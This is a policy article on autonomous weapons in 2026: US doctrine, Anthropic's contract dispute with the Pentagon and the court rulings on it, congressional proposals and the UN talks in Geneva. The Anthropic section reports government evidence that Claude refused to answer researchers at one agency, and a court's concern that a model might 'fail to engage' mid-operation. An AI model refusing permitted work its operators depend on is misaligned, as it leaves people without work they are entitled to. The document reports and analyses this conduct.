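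Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the American radio station WFMD. That rules out very little, because somebody has to launch every weapon. Another official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, an operator has always been in the loop. This is wrong, because the directive allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. The same official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The official was right about the software, but named the operator first, even though the operator may have had the least control.

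American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is vague on purpose. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings. That is reasonable, since an interceptor defending a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone searching a village, but the phrase prohibits nothing until somebody specifies which levels are inappropriate. America's allies use similar phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles.

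Manufacturers have a harder problem, because their customers want autonomy and much of the public doesn't. According to Just Security, defence companies describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. STM denied that its Kargu-2 attacks without an operator's order. Anduril has advertised teams of autonomous aircraft with a single operator "on the loop", although its chief executive has said that the operator approves each attack. If only a setting or a rule in the manual requires that approval, the customer can drop the requirement.

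A promise about human control of drones restrains an army only if others could discover a breach and the army would face consequences for it. "None of our drones can attack until an operator has confirmed the target" meets the first condition, because an enemy who captured a drone could examine its software and publish the findings. "A human is always in the loop" does not, because almost any arrangement fits that description.

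Even a vague promise has some value. Because the Pentagon had given an assurance, reporters could compare it with the Pentagon's doctrine, and an officer who objects to a new weapon can quote it. But fear of publicity can also lead to secrecy. The Pentagon hasn't released its new targeting doctrine, for instance. In such cases, bad publicity may change what people know about a weapon without changing how the army uses it.

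### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can limit use more firmly than a spokesman can if it writes the limit into a contract or the product. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to do this in 2026, though it did not object to military work in general. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

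The dispute began with a policy for all suppliers. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic would not accept those terms for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

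Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that today's most advanced AI systems are too unreliable for such weapons and would endanger American soldiers and civilians. He adds that without proper oversight the weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He supports the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine, thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence, and says the Pentagon turned down his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He doesn't call fully autonomous weapons wrong in principle, so his objection could disappear as the technology improves.

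The Pentagon said it would buy AI only from companies that allowed every lawful use. Trump said he would never let a "woke company" dictate how the military fights. Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but thought a company could still decline to sell its product for two purposes. He also pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by threatening both to label Anthropic a security risk and to use emergency powers to compel its help.

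Even if the Pentagon didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, it could have had a reason to reject a supplier's ban on them. People can disagree in the middle of an operation about whether a particular use is banned, and an army has good reason not to depend on a supplier that might then say no. A company has an equally good reason not to supply a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail, and the Pentagon could have gone to a competitor.

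On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation could cover only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, and that Anthropic would sue. The two laws led to two cases with opposite results.

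| Law behind the designation | Court | Result | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Anthropic won | The law requires a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have, and the government had retaliated against it for its views |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | The Pentagon won, 2–1 | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail during an operation, whatever Anthropic's motives |

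The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, had already sided with Anthropic in March in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In August, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

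The judges in Washington gave more weight to the war. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they had earlier contrasted a limited financial loss to one company with courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through Claude's training, so a defence system that relied on the model might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* also reports the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

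Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, but the government disagrees. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use, and that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. As the law firm describes them, neither example involved an autonomous weapon, so they support the fear that Claude might refuse a task but don't show that the limit on autonomous weapons had ever hindered the military.

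Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

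Anthropic's refusal limited what the Pentagon could do with one company's model, but it did not affect cheap drones, which run small recognition programs that anybody can download. Other suppliers may also conclude that such limits can cost them billions of dollars in business, as Anthropic says its own did.

### The rules in Washington

Leaving the limits on autonomous weapons to elected governments rather than companies works only if those governments set limits. The main limits on American autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

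Trump ordered the update on 5 June in a presidential memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11. The update is due within 90 days and must ensure that AI systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", but the order doesn't mention human judgment.

Other parts of NSPM-11 relate to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must make sure no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block or alter an AI system that soldiers depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

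NSPM-11 also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as letting people monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone with no link after launch doesn't seem to meet this definition, because nobody can monitor or correct it. If the Pentagon took the word literally, the memorandum would be stricter than the existing directive. But the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up adoption, so a literal reading seems unlikely.

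The deadline for the revised directive was 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published one, and no press report shows that it had issued one. It may have missed the deadline or withheld the text, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", therefore remains the public standard, and it is unknown whether the new version will keep that wording.

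Hegseth's January strategy suggests a looser approach than the 2023 directive. According to the Department of War's summary, the directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy. The January strategy discusses responsible AI under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. CSIS would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even if a separate aircraft drops the bomb. That change would extend the rules to systems that help plan attacks, where a person may only confirm what the software has chosen.

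The six questions in Senator Gallego's letter to Hegseth include what safeguards exist against attacks on friendly troops and civilians, whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone assigned to analyse civilian harm. His office set a deadline of 26 June, and he had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried because he expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to put the human role into law.

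The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a law on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes it as largely in favour of the weapons, with conditions. The law would keep the phrase about appropriate human judgment and add that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind the choice of targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. The law would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

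A strict reading of these conditions would rule out a drone that nobody can contact after launch. The Pentagon might argue that a timer is a way of ending the operation, but a timer doesn't give anyone manual control. The required records would preserve much of the evidence that investigators now lose when the drone explodes. However, testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds, and the House version of the bill leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would become law.

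The Pentagon is preparing to use such weapons on a much larger scale. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star officer in charge. The Straits Times reports that the last new command was US Space Command in 2019. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for proposing a commander to Trump and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

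A new command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The memo describes the command's mission partly as "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than one's own side. A command with that mission will want many cheap weapons quickly and may resist slow reviews. But Congress could question one officer about those weapons, which is easier than following programmes scattered across the armed forces.

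### The talks in Geneva

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework. Its 128 member states have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

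A group of government experts will write the text and recommend what legal force it should have, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. It could become a binding protocol or remain a set of voluntary principles. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a binding text in two years, just as opponents in November blocked a mandate to negotiate one.

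*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of binding negotiations and that the United States was among those opposed. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. That number is larger partly because the body is larger, and perhaps also because states find it easier to support "an instrument" than a binding one.

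In earlier rounds of the talks, supporters such as Austria argued that existing law doesn't settle how much control a person must keep over an attack. They also feared an arms race and the spread of cheap autonomous weapons to armed groups. A binding rule would help limit an arms race because few armies will give up an advantage if their rivals can keep it. It would also restore some of the political risk of using force, since a government that broke the rule would face a more precise charge than having used too little judgment.

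The United States and Russia have argued that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. American diplomats have added that autonomy could make attacks more precise and save civilians, and that an early ban might therefore prevent useful technology. China has supported a ban on a narrow class of weapons, defined partly by being impossible to stop after launch. The argument from existing law is partly right, since that law already prohibits attacks on civilians by any weapon, but the law doesn't specify whether a commander may launch a weapon at a target nobody has seen.

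A more difficult objection is that a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs an operator's decision to kill and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which an army can change in minutes. A state that obeyed the ban could not be sure that its enemy did. Still, a ban that nobody can fully verify could influence what companies advertise, what armies train for and what soldiers consider normal.

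The ICRC proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people is easier to apply. It would have covered the reported test near Chasiv Yar, where the drones attacked soldiers, but it would not cover a drone that selects propane tanks. It would presumably also allow an attack on a battle tank with three soldiers inside, so it would protect people from being targeted more than from being killed.

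The scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on what has to be predictable. If a known error rate is enough, the ban would allow well-tested drones. If users must be able to foresee what the weapon will hit, it would prohibit almost every drone that searches a road for targets, and states that use such drones would be unlikely to sign.

The treaty against anti-personnel mines is the usual precedent for banning a weapon without the states that oppose a ban. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a ban in 1996, so willing states negotiated one elsewhere and adopted it the next year. More than 160 states joined, though not the United States, Russia or China, and many members destroyed their stocks. In 2025 the Baltic states, Finland and Poland began to withdraw, citing the threat from Russia, and Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations. A treaty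 on autonomous weapons could run into similar trouble, because the countries most afraid of invasion also have the strongest reason to want drones that jamming can't stop.
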